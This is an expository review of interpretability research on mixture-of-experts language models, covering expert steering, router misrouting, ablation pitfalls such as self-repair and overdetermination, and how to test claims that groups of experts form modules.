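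Two further controls make it unlikely that just any strongly weighted expert would have the same effect. At full strength, the religion path made religion words 3.7 times as likely as did a path of experts that the model uses equally often, and 6.6 times as likely as did a path of experts with equally long outputs. On the second word list, the ratios were 7.4 and 1.5. The choice of expert therefore matters, but how much depends on the comparison.

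In OLMoE, the same bonus also raised the total weight of the active experts from its usual level of about 0.4 to about 0.98. The clock-time path then had no effect on the share of digits. When the researchers restored the usual total, the share rose from 0.043 to 0.281, although only 4 of 40 continuations began with a valid time. The unmodified model also assigned the steered text a very low probability, at 5.9 nats per token compared with 0.8 for its own text.

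Steering shows that a path can push the output in some direction, but not whether the model normally relies on that path to produce religious words or clock times. The researchers tried to find out by removing single experts, but the results were inconclusive.

### Better routes that the router does not take

*When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made much smaller changes to routes. The researchers took reasoning that a model had written and that led to a correct answer, mostly on hard mathematics problems. At each token, they added random noise to the router's scores for its 32 highest-ranked experts, then selected the usual number of experts with the highest new scores. They repeated this 32 times to get 32 alternative routes. For each route, the model recomputed the routing weights for the selected experts and ran its remaining layers, and the researchers recorded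 the probability it gave to the next token in the original reasoning.

They sorted tokens into three groups by the average probability over the alternative routes: confident (above 0.9), ambiguous (0.5 to 0.9) and fragile (0.5 or less). The table gives percentages for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tokens | 78.7 | 14.3 | 6.9 |
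| How often the router's own route was the best of the 33 | 51.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Probability of the next token on the router's route | 99.6 | 77.9 | 40.2 |
| Probability of the next token on the best route | 99.8 | 88.9 | 60.6 |

For nearly four tokens in five, no tested route made any practical difference. For fragile tokens, the best route raised the probability by about 20 percentage points without extra computation. The same pattern appeared in gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE, with gaps of 12 to 25 points for fragile tokens. In Qwen3 the gap was smaller in the first and middle layers, at 11 and 13 points. Changing the route can therefore have a large effect, but only on a minority of tokens, so an average over a whole text would largely hide it.

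It is harder to say that the router made mistakes, because Yoon and colleagues chose the best route after seeing the next token, which the router could not do. The highest of 32 random draws from a bell curve lies about two standard deviations above the average. If the alternatives scattered around the router's own route with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a gap of about 20 points would appear even if nobody could have predicted which route would do best. The "right" token is also just the one the model wrote, and at a fragile token there may have been several good continuations. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overstate the room for improvement.

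A fairer comparison is with a route picked at random from the 33, which would be the best 3 per cent of the time and among the best ten 30 per cent of the time. For fragile tokens, the router's route was the best 0.8 per cent of the time and among the best ten 36.7 per cent of the time, so it was a fairly typical route. This supports the claim that the router's ranking gives little information about which route is best for these tokens, at least among the experts it already ranks highly.

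Yoon and colleagues trace this to how MoE models learn. In the notation used earlier for an MoE layer, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score of expert $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_j} = \begin{cases} g_j\; \nabla_y L \cdot \bigl(f_j(h) - y\bigr) & \text{if expert } j \text{ ran,} \\ 0 & \text{if it did not.} \end{cases}$$

Training compares the output $f_j(h)$ of each expert that ran with the combined output $y$, and raises the expert's score if moving $y$ towards $f_j(h)$ would lower the loss. This comparison is impossible for an expert that did not run, because it has no output. In models that apply the softmax to all the experts before selecting some, an unselected expert's score still gets a gradient, because it appears in the denominator of every weight. But that gradient does not depend on what the expert would have output.

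Most MoE models also have a load-balancing rule, which discourages the router from sending too many tokens to the same experts. This can lead the router to use other experts, but the rule depends only on the router's scores and how many tokens each expert receives, not on which expert would have predicted a given token better. Without that signal, the router can choose poorly, though it can still learn indirectly from similar tokens that took a different route.

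Yoon and colleagues tested whether a router could do better by retraining only the router in the last layer, rewarding it for choosing the better routes they had found. Two models then solved slightly more competition problems when given several attempts. But the router's choices improved only slightly. The figures for the three groups of tokens imply that, on the original reasoning texts, the average probability of the next token rose by only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points. A router may be able to close some of the 20-point gap, but most of it seems to depend on hindsight.

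### A router and experts designed to be legible

In the models so far, researchers had to find out by experiment what an expert does. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* describes small language models, with about 80 million parameters, in which the experts are simple enough to inspect directly. Each has rank one, which means that it reads one direction in the token's vector and writes one direction:

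$$f_j(h) = u_j\,\operatorname{SiLU}(d_j \cdot h).$$

SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input for large positive ones. The expert's output is a multiple of $u_j$ for every token. Multiplying $u_j$ by the matrix that the model uses to score words shows which words the expert favours. For one expert, these include London, Paris, Berlin and Rome.

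The router compresses the token's vector to 64 numbers and compares its direction with that of each expert's centroid, a learned point. The higher the cosine of the angle between them, the higher the expert's score. To steer a token, the researchers add a chosen expert's centroid to these 64 numbers, which changes the routing but not the vector that the experts process. When they steered towards an expert for words about time, the probability of such words rose by a median of 321 per cent over 44 prompts. For an expert in place names, the median rise was 56 per cent over 39 prompts. Steering had little effect on some other categories, such as words about family and teams (3 per cent).

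They also blocked experts, so the router sent tokens to the next expert on its list instead. Blocking the time expert lowered the probability of time words by 33.7 per cent, and blocking the place-name expert lowered the probability of place names by 23.2 per cent. Blocking the experts they had picked for numbers and for connecting words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely sent tokens from the test prompts to those experts.

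Blocking a random expert had no effect either, but this control is very weak. Each layer has 1,024 experts and a token uses at most 12 of them, so a randomly chosen expert would almost never have run anyway. A better control would block another expert that was active on the same prompt.

The paper calls these experts "monosemantic by construction", meaning that each has a single meaning, but the construction guarantees only that each has a single direction. When the researchers inspected the experts' word lists, only about 15 per cent clearly belonged to one category, and 65 per cent were moderately mixed.

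Steering also worked with an ordinary linear router, so it doesn't require a legible one. The researchers added a constant to the target's score, as Athmaram and colleagues did, and steering towards place names made those words 293 per cent more probable. In the corresponding test of the cosine router, steering towards time words made them 107 per cent more probable. Because the categories differ, these figures don't show which router is easier to steer.

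The word lists come from $u_j$, the expert's output direction, not from the routing, so they don't support the claim that cosine routing's centroids make an expert's speciality visible. These experts are comparatively easy to understand because their outputs are so simple, and rank-one experts behind a linear router should have the same advantage.

### A router that the model cannot do without

Taylor (2026), in *Directional Routing in Transformers*, applies routing weights to parts of each attention head's output. Every head learns four directions $d_k$, and a router decides how much of each to remove:

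$$o' = o - \sum_{k=1}^{4} \rho_k\,(o \cdot d_k)\,d_k.$$

Each weight $\rho_k$ lies between 0 and 1, and the weights need not sum to 1. If a head outputs $(3, 4)$ and the router gives the direction $(1, 0)$ a weight of 0.5, the result is $(1.5, 4)$. The router computes one set of weights for the whole text rather than one for each token.

Taylor trained a model with 433 million parameters in this way and then set all the weights to zero, so that nothing was removed. Accuracy on a test of induction (continuing a pattern that occurred earlier in the text) fell from 93.4 per cent to 0.0. Removing the three heads Taylor had identified as responsible for induction lowered it only to 92.5 per cent. Removing control heads lowered it further, to 86.6 per cent, so the three heads may not have been the right ones. On eight factual prompts, the probability of the correct answer fell almost to zero, but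 it was sometimes low to begin with. For example, the model normally gave "Paris" a probability of only 0.12 per cent after "The capital of France is".

These results show that the trained model needs its router, but not what the individual weights mean. The model learned to work with outputs from which the router had removed a good deal, since the average weight in every layer was above 0.5. Setting all the weights to zero made every head pass on material that later layers had not received during training. A breakdown is unsurprising, and it would look much the same whether the weights encoded grammar rules, topics or nothing a person could name.

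A more informative test keeps the router's influence but changes the pattern of weights. When Taylor set every weight to 0.5, the score for "Paris" hardly changed, from 4.73 with the learned weights to 4.10 with equal weights. With no removal, it was −6.21. For this prompt, the score depended much more on the router removing something than on the particular weights.

Results on longer texts, however, suggest that the exact weights matter. Perplexity was 15.0 with the learned weights and 3,575 with the best constant weight that Taylor found, a rise in loss of about 5.5 nats. This is hard to reconcile with another of Taylor's results, in which turning the routing off in all layers raised the loss by only 3.87 nats. Turning it off is the same as using a constant weight of zero, and the best constant should do at least as well as zero. Perhaps the two tests used different texts. Without an explanation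 for the discrepancy, it is hard to say how much the model depends on the exact weights.

The weights would also be a poor guide to which layers matter. They varied most between mathematics, code, prose and factual texts in the first layer, so that layer would stand out most on a chart. Yet turning off routing there slightly improved perplexity, from 15.0 to 14.1. Routing mattered most in the layer where the weights varied least, and turning it off there raised perplexity to 57.6. However, swapping the early-layer weights between prose and code raised the loss by 5.5 nats. This suggests that using the wrong route can do more harm than turning routing off, though the comparison isn't exact because the swap covered more than one layer.

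Taylor tested the meaning of some weights. The word lists for 25 directions suggested that they stood for articles such as "the", and changing these directions' weights lowered the probability of an article by 6.2 per cent on 50 texts. This is the right kind of evidence because it links particular weights to a predicted change in the output. But the effect is small, Taylor reports no comparison with randomly chosen directions, and all the results come from a single training run.

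### The claim that the layout of routes hardly matters

Even if routes have such effects, a model's quality barely depends on how it arranges them, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) found in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*. They used the same kind of model as those with cosine routing and rank-one experts, and trained five versions with different layouts. In one, each token passes through twelve experts at once in every layer. In another, it passes through four at a time, and the router chooses again after each step. They also tried routers that are never trained.

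| Routing | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Linear router, with 5.3 times as many routing parameters | 32.76 |
| Cosine router, enlarged to match | 33.14 |
| Five layouts with the smaller cosine router, 15 runs | 33.93–34.72 |
| No experts, with the same computation per token | 34.49 |
| Random centroids that never change | 35.03 |
| Experts assigned by a fixed rule based on position | 36.04 |

In a statistical test, the five layouts were equivalent to within about one point of perplexity. The fixed rule, which ignores what the token is, was only about two points worse than the best of them. The result for random centroids fits the geometric argument of Wang and colleagues. If the vectors already group similar tokens, even an arbitrary router will send similar tokens to the same experts, which can then learn to process them.

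But two points are a lot in these models, because the experts contribute so little. An ordinary layer with the same computation per token reached 34.49, and even the best run of the five layouts improved on that by only 0.56, which is less than the margin of one point. Both routers that never learn did worse than the ordinary layer, so the experts helped only when the routing was good enough. Ternovtsii and Bilak ran the two unlearned versions only once each, and results from models this small are weak evidence about a model with 30 billion parameters.

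Changing a token's route in a trained model may have a large effect even if the layout itself is unimportant. Similarly, a country can choose either side of the road to drive on, but its drivers can't safely switch sides halfway through a journey. Ternovtsii and Bilak tested this in the version of their model that chooses experts three times per layer. After training, the three choices were 97 per cent identical, yet making the model reuse its first choice for all three steps raised perplexity from 34.62 to 37.26, or by about 0.07 nats. That is slightly more than the 0.06 nats lost by training with a fixed routing rule from the start instead of the best learned layout.

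To settle this, researchers could train two larger models that differ only in whether the router learns or keeps its random centroids. They could then reroute the same tokens in both, giving the substitute experts the weights of those they replace. If this changed the output about equally in the two models, the effect of a route would come mainly from experts adapting to the tokens they receive. They could also build a religion path in each model and promote it at a natural weight. If promoting the path raised the probability of religion words only in the model with the learned router, learning would have given the routes a significance that random centroids don't provide. If it worked in both, a path could have a predictable effect on the output even when the router never learned to choose it.

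## When can an ablation result be trusted?

If ablations can also mislead, as a sceptic might argue, a mismatch between a routing weight and an ablation does not by itself show which of the two is wrong. Researchers who test routing weights usually assume the ablation is right. For example, when masking the embedding in Javadov's model had an effect out of proportion to its weight, the natural conclusion was that the weight was misleading.

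### Removing the wrong thing

The simplest failure is a programming mistake. Huang found one in existing code for ablating attention heads. The code zeroed a head-sized slice of the layer's output after the output projection had mixed the heads together. Suppose two heads output 2 and 3, and the projection turns these into their sum and difference, 5 and −1. Zeroing the first head before the projection gives 3 and −3. Zeroing the first number after the projection gives 0 and −1, and the −1 still depends on both heads.

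Huang compared this faulty method with a correct one on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using copying prompts like "river stone apple cloud. river stone apple". The effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057. None of the top five heads under one method were in the top five under the other, which would happen about 84 per cent of the time if the two rankings were unrelated. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001.

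Researchers can test for this mistake, and it isn't a reason to avoid ablating heads correctly. Huang's code checks that the intervention zeroes only the chosen head's numbers before the projection, and that turning the intervention off restores the original output exactly. A similar check on the total weight of the remaining experts would catch the rescaling error that broke DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

### A score that can move

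Even a correct ablation can seem to do nothing if the score cannot fall. GPT-2 small solved none of Huang's 200 addition problems, so measuring accuracy would make every head look irrelevant to arithmetic. On copying, the model scored 99.5 per cent, so accuracy could fall, but it could still miss an effect. The average log-probability of the right word was −0.83 nats, equivalent to a probability of about 0.44. An ablation that reduced the log-probability by 0.41 nats would lower this to 0.29, but accuracy would not change on any prompt where the right word was still the most likely one. Huang therefore measured log-probability, which can fall in both cases.

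Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying prompts and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them worsened performance by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of five heads had as large an effect. These heads clearly matter for copying in this model.

Whether the heads matter for copying in particular is much less clear. Removing them also lowered the log-probability of the right answers in arithmetic, by about 0.27 nats. The effects on the two tasks differed by 0.139 nats, compared with an average of 0.011 nats for random sets of heads ($p = 0.078$). In a larger rerun with 500 examples, which Huang had committed to in advance, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and the $p$-value rose to 0.274, meaning that more than a quarter of the random sets looked at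 least as specific to copying. The heads in DistilGPT2 did pass this test ($p = 0.001$). For GPT-2, Huang claims only an intervention effect, the third step on the ladder of claims, and not a specific contribution.

The choice of comparison task may partly explain this result. GPT-2 small can't add, so removing a head can't damage that ability, and the drop in arithmetic must have some other cause, such as a change in the probability the model assigns to numbers in general. A second task that the model performs well would be a better control, both here and in tests of whether a group of experts serves one subject. But four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where damage could easily affect many tasks at once.

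### States that never occurred in training

An ablation has to replace what it removes with something. Suppose a component's output always lies between 9 and 11, and later layers respond to its distance from 10. That distance is normally at most 1. Setting the output to zero raises the distance to 10, ten times the largest value that occurred in training. This abnormal input could cause a large drop in the score even if the component had never carried anything useful.

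| Replacement | What the later layers receive | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 on every prompt | The value may never have occurred in training |
| Mean | The component's average over a set of prompts | The average may not be a value the component ever takes |
| Resampled | The component's value on another prompt | The value may contradict the rest of the current prompt |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | The constant may make up for part of the loss |

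In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) consider resampling probably the most principled choice, because every inserted value occurs naturally. Inserting the mean can be as unnatural as inserting zero. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) repeats an example from Neel Nanda in which the joint values of two neurons always lie on a circle, so their average is the centre, a pair of values the neurons never take.

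Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information about the prompt that the model needed. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the model process the prompt as if it were a different one or puts the model in a state unlike any that occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that keeps the model's output closest to the original. They tested this on GPT-2 small, using prompts where the model has to identify which of two people receives something. For the median component, the optimal constant did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zeroing, 17.7 per cent as much as resampling and 33.0 per cent as much as using the mean.

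Li and Janson attribute the entire excess to spoofing, since a constant contains no information about individual prompts. On this view, most of the damage from zeroing a typical component is weak evidence about the information it carried. But they fitted the constant to the task, so it may also supply a useful default, for instance by making names more likely in general. They measure how well the model could do without the component's information about each prompt, which is not quite the same as how much the model relies on the component.

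A smaller effect isn't always more accurate either. Mean and resampled replacements remove only what varies between the reference prompts, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. If every prompt calls for a name, a component that signals that a name comes next has the same output on all of them, so replacing that output with its average would change nothing. Zeroing it might ruin the answer.

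Researchers can answer this objection by repeating the experiment with other replacement values. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reran its main experiments with means because there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) replaced a model's weights instead of its activations, and found that using zero or the weights' overall mean changed the output by almost the same amount (the median gap was about 2 per cent). However, that mean was very close to zero, so the result is little evidence that the two replacements would also agree for components whose mean is far from zero.

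Huang ablated heads only by zeroing them and acknowledges that this may have inflated the effects. The random heads partly control for this because they were zeroed too, but zeroing would disrupt a head with a large average output more than one with a small output. Javadov's masks may also inflate the effects, because a softmax never gives a source a weight of exactly zero. Substituting the weights from another prompt would show how much of the 6.38-nat drop depends on using exact zeros.

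### Two causes that each suffice

The opposite error is to find no effect and conclude that the model doesn't use the component. Mueller explains the problem with an example of what philosophers call overdetermination. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if only one rock is removed, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither mattered.

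For a network, let two components P and Q both have the value 1, and let a later component compute

$$\text{output} = \min(1,\; P + Q).$$

If either of two components, P and Q, is enough to make the output 1, removing one leaves the output at 1, and it falls to 0 only when both are removed. Mueller recommends ablating sets of components, and also activating components on prompts where they are normally inactive. When P and Q are both 0, raising P to 1 raises the output to 1, which shows that P can produce the effect.

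Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown complete overdetermination in a large language model. Effects in these models mostly add up, so removing one of several similar components usually causes at least a small drop. Researchers can miss this drop if their measurements are noisy or they ignore effects below some threshold.

Patching can reveal a component that ablation misses, even when the components' effects add up. Khemais (2026) proves this for an idealised network in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*. If a component adds $\beta\,\alpha(x)$ to the score on prompt $x$, then patching in its value from prompt $A$ while the network processes prompt $B$ changes the score by $\beta\,(\alpha(A) - \alpha(B))$, whereas ablating it changes the score by $-\beta\,\alpha(B)$. Suppose two components each add −1 on prompt $B$ and +2 on prompt $A$, and the network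 answers "yes" when the total is positive. On $B$ the total is −2, so the answer is "no". Removing either component raises the total to −1, which leaves the answer unchanged, but patching in either component's value from $A$ raises the total to +1 and changes the answer to "yes".

### Backup heads

Unlike in the cases so far, other components sometimes compensate for an ablation, which is called self-repair. The best-known example comes from a circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2 small. The model reads "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, help to write the right name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three, and the right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57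 to 1.68.

Mueller classes this as pre-emption, as when Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's would have broken it. According to Mueller, ordinary ablation would detect Suzy's rock and miss only Billy's. That is true only if the backup is imperfect, as it is in this case, because ablation would miss both if the backup were perfect.

To find backups, Gong and colleagues measured each head's ablation effect in the intact model and again after removing the name movers, then ranked heads by how much the effect grew. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent using ordinary single ablations and 50 per cent by chance. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to 40 per cent, so the growth depends on which heads are missing. They also proved that a fully dormant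 backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in every measurement of single components in the intact model.

The most direct evidence that the backups make up for the loss comes from an experiment in which Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and fixed the eight backups at their normal outputs. Fixing the backups reduced the right name's lead by another 0.57. Without the backups' response, the loss would therefore have been about 0.85 instead of 0.28, so the response hid about two-thirds of it. The method did less well outside this circuit. In twelve further tests, the growth score agreed with measured repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

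### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether this is repair. They argue that the components that seem to compensate were already responding to the removed signal in the intact model. Rushing and Nanda (2024) give a simple version of the idea in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. An early component adds $x$ to a word's score, and a later one responds to that signal by subtracting $0.7x$. When a researcher removes the early component, the later one no longer subtracts anything, so the score falls by only $0.3x$ even though no other component has taken over its function.

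Ahmad and colleagues tested four language models of seven to nine billion parameters on whether statements are true. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model they identified one or two core neurons responsible for 53 to 57 per cent of the difference in the verdict. They then varied the core's signal gradually. If a core neuron has the value $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner, setting it to $v$ gives a dose of

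$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a' - a.$$

A dose of 1 is the normal signal, 0 is neutral between true and false, and −1 is the partner's signal.

On this scale, zeroing a neuron may not remove its signal. Suppose a core neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which is twice the strength of a full reversal, and +2 on the false statement, which doubles the signal the ablation was supposed to remove. Mean-ablation is neutral on average if the reference set is balanced, but the dose for individual pairs in these experiments reached a magnitude of 5.1.

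For each later component $r$, Ahmad and colleagues measured its contribution $E_r$, the amount by which the right verdict's lead shrinks when $r$ takes the value it would have on the partner statement. Between doses of −1 and 1, the contribution roughly followed a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ shows how a component's contribution changes with the core's signal. A component with a positive slope is called a relay, and one with a negative slope is called a counterweight. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B had an intercept of −0.195 and a slope of −0.653. On the fitted line, it contributes −0.85 in the intact model, −0.20 at the neutral dose and +0.46 after a full reversal. Someone who compared only the intact model with the neutral dose would see a rise of 0.65 and might report that the neuron had compensated, when it had mostly stopped opposing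 the verdict.

Of the 81 components the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 negative and 16 positive. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at the half doses with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. The network's parameters alone partly predicted the size of the slope, with a rank correlation of 0.73. In the name-mover circuit, seven of the ten heads the method could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

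These results are good evidence that many components respond gradually instead of switching on when something breaks, but weaker evidence that nothing is being repaired. A backup whose contribution grows gradually as signal is lost would also have a negative slope. Gong and colleagues found such a gradual response when they removed one, two and then three name movers. A counterweight can also have a positive intercept, so it need not oppose the right answer in the intact model. Whether a component's response is "releasing a brake" or "calling on a backup" therefore depends on its contribution at the normal dose as well as the slope.

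Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose output vocabulary included words for truth or falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold elsewhere. The half doses lie between the fitted ones, and many smooth curves would pass that test. The researchers also accept that a true backup would contradict their account. Such a component would have almost no connection to the core in the intact model and would become active only after an ablation. Whether or not their account is right, the total drop after an ablation understates what the removed component contributed whenever later components offset part of the loss.

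### Training a model to show its parts

One could also train a network that has fewer such responses, instead of correcting for them. Kerce (March 2026) tried this in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, using two small transformers with the same unusual design, which keeps a token's identity separate from the information the model gathers from its context. Kerce trained one only on the final layer's next-token predictions and the other on every layer's, which should make the layers depend less on one another. Kerce then zeroed pairs of heads in the last layer and measured the change in the probability of the right answer.

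| Task | Test cases | Every layer trained to predict | Only the last layer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping capital letters | 8 | −11.4% | −2.1% | 5.4 |
| Matching pronouns to gender | 16 | −2.0% | −0.3% | 6.7 |
| Resolving ambiguous pronouns | 50 | +1.15% | +0.05% | 23 |

Kerce concludes that the training makes ablation effects 5 to 23 times larger. The figure of 23 is unreliable because it is the ratio of two averages whose confidence intervals both include zero (−0.38 to 3.12 and −0.12 to 0.23). Both averages are also positive, which means that removing the heads slightly helped, if it had any effect. The other two ratios are based on only 8 and 16 cases. The training also did not always make the effects larger. Removing the heads that track names lowered the gender score by 3.3 per cent in the ordinary model but by only 0.2 per cent in the specially trained one.

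On the ambiguous pronouns, the effect of removing heads varied much more from case to case in the specially trained model, with a standard deviation of 6.32 per cent against 0.63 per cent in the other. Its individual answers evidently depended more on these heads, although the averages hardly moved. This could mean that the heads have clearer functions, as Kerce believes, or that the model is more easily disturbed in general. Removing random heads from both models would help to distinguish these explanations. Each model has only 6 layers of 6 heads and was trained on grade-school texts, so whether the approach works for larger models remains open.

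### From an effect to a role

Suppose an ablation passes all these checks, and removing head H reliably makes the model worse at copying "cloud". This shows that the model relies on H, but H could be doing any of several jobs whose loss would cause the same drop in performance.

| Possible reason for the drop | Further test | Result if the reason is right |
|---|---|---|
| H supplies a constant that later layers expect | Replace H's output with its average over many copying prompts | The drop mostly disappears |
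| H helps with text in general | Ablate H on other tasks that the model does well | Those scores drop about as much |
| H tells a later head where to look | Ablate H but hold the later head's attention weights at their normal values | The drop mostly disappears |
| H carries the word itself | Patch in H's output from a prompt whose answer is "lamp" | "Lamp" becomes more likely |

More than one of these reasons can be true at once, so a positive result in one row does not rule out the others. The last test is the most informative about content because it predicts a specific new answer, which general damage would be very unlikely to produce. To show how H finds the word, a researcher would also have to change the earlier words and check that H's attention moves as predicted.

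### When no effect means no use

A null result is harder to establish than a positive one. The average effect has to be small, with a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any effect that matters, and the effects on individual prompts have to be small too. The previous block in Javadov's model would fail this last condition, because masking it changed some answers but hardly changed the average.

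The next step is to look for other components that could be compensating for the ablated one. In the earlier example of P and Q, the intact network's output is 1. A component is "held" when the researcher fixes it at its normal value so that it can't respond to the ablation.

| What is true | Remove P | Remove Q | Remove both | Remove P, Q held | Remove Q, P held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P is idle and Q does the work | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
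| P and Q both work, and either is enough | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| P works, and Q steps in if P fails | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Q works, and P steps in if Q fails | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Removing P alone gives the same null result in every row, even though the network uses P in the second and third. Removing both components distinguishes an idle P from the other cases, but only if the researcher also removes Q alone. Holding components fixed distinguishes a backup from two causes that are each sufficient. In the last row, the intact network doesn't use P but would need it if Q failed, so an engineer who deleted both P and Q as idle would break the model.

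In a real model nobody knows in advance which component is Q. Gong and colleagues' method makes the search manageable when researchers already know the main components, but starting from a component that seems idle could mean testing very many combinations. Whether a component counts as used also depends on where one measures. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who ducks to avoid a falling boulder. The boulder made the hiker duck, but the hiker would also have survived if no boulder had fallen. Similarly, a component can change what a later component does without changing the model's answer, and a test that measures only the answer will miss this effect.

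Mueller suggests building small models with known cases of overdetermination and pre-emption. Researchers could add idle components, run the whole series of ablations without being told which components are idle, and count how often they mistake a working component for an idle one. If that error rate were low, and stayed low in larger models with planted backups, then finding no effect in the same series of tests would be good evidence that a model doesn't use a component on the prompts tested.

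## How to test a claim read off routing weights

People who look at the routing of an MoE model often conclude that certain experts form a module for a language or a skill. The obvious test is to remove those experts, but a drop in performance can also come from general damage, an unrepresentative choice of texts or chance. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) tested six such claims on Cohere's language model Command A+, with checks for most of these problems. The model has 218 billion parameters, of which 25 billion are active for any one token (Cohere, 2026). The router sends each token to eight of the 128 experts in a layer, and one shared expert processes every token.

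### Writing the claim as a prediction

The claim "these experts form a module for Arabic" may mean only that the router favours them on Arabic text, which routing data are enough to show. Usually it also means that the model needs these experts for Arabic and can largely do without them elsewhere. Removing the experts tests this second claim, which is false if the model still handles Arabic just as well or if its performance on other languages drops about as much.

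To make the prediction testable, Salomone and colleagues had to say how much harm counts. Let $\Delta_A$ be the rise in loss on Arabic when the model loses the supposed Arabic experts, and $\Delta_B$ the rise on some other language $B$. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the rise on Arabic when the model loses random groups of equally many experts. The experts count as a module if

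$$\Delta_A > \mu + 2\sigma \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_B \Delta_B \le \tfrac{1}{3}\,\Delta_A .$$

The left-hand condition is met if removing the group harms performance on Arabic more than random removals do, and the right-hand condition tests whether that harm is selective. The researchers set both conditions before they saw the effect of removing any of the six groups.

### Fixing the groups before the ablation

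Salomone and colleagues call the groups families. To form them, they ran labelled texts through the model and recorded each expert's routing mass on each kind of text. They then ranked the experts by lift, which normally means an expert's share of the routing mass on one kind of text divided by its share overall. An expert with 3 per cent of the routing mass on Arabic and 1 per cent overall has a lift of 3. The 16 experts with the highest lift for Arabic became the Arabic family. The other families were for Chinese, Spanish, maths, code and general reasoning.

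The researchers wrote down all six families and their supposed roles before removing any experts. Removing almost any group of experts will harm some tasks more than others, so anyone who names a group only after removing it can nearly always report having found a module.

There are other reasonable ways to choose the experts. Bandarkar and colleagues compared the share of tokens that reach each expert in, say, maths text with its share in general text, and kept the experts whose share rose by more than a threshold, often 0.3. An expert whose share rises from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent has a lift of 5 but a difference of only 0.004. Ranking by lift can therefore select experts that hardly ever run, and removing them would do little even if they were highly specialised.

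A bigger worry is that Salomone and colleagues seem to identify experts by number alone and to mask the same 16 numbers in every layer. Expert 30 in one layer is a different network from expert 30 in the next, and nothing in ordinary training gives them related functions. If this reading is right, a family in this 32-layer model contains about 500 networks, many of which may have no special connection with Arabic. Masking them all together would make real modules harder to find. Choosing the top 16 experts separately in each layer would avoid the problem.

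### Checking the ablation and comparing it with random groups

The researchers removed a family of experts by setting its router scores to minus infinity before the router chose its top eight experts. They confirmed that the number of tokens reaching the masked experts fell from thousands to zero. This check would catch an intervention in the wrong place, like the misplaced head ablations that Huang found. But each token still passes through eight experts, because substitutes replace the masked ones. The test therefore measures how much worse the substitutes are, and self-repair in later layers may hide part of the difference.

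Removing the family raised the model's loss on Arabic by 1.80 nats per token, which took its perplexity from 8.2 to 49. Removing 16 random experts also raised the loss, and the top of the random band, $\mu + 2\sigma$, was 0.64 nats, enough to raise perplexity by about 90 per cent. Without this comparison, a family that raised the loss by 0.6 nats would have looked important. The general-reasoning family failed the comparison, since removing it raised the loss by 0.10 nats and the top of the random band was 0.19.

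The band comes from only about ten random groups, and Salomone and colleagues warn that it does not amount to a proper $p$-value. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) describes a stricter version that uses 100 random groups. To pass, a candidate must be shown to do more harm than over 90 per cent of random groups. Ten draws can never show this at the usual 5 per cent level, because a candidate that does more harm than exactly 90 per cent of random groups would still beat all ten with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. The test needs at least 29 draws, or 46 if the researcher divides the 5 per cent among six families. More draws would probably not change the comparison for Arabic, where the gap is very wide, but they could change it for Chinese, where the rise is 0.63 against a band of 0.42.

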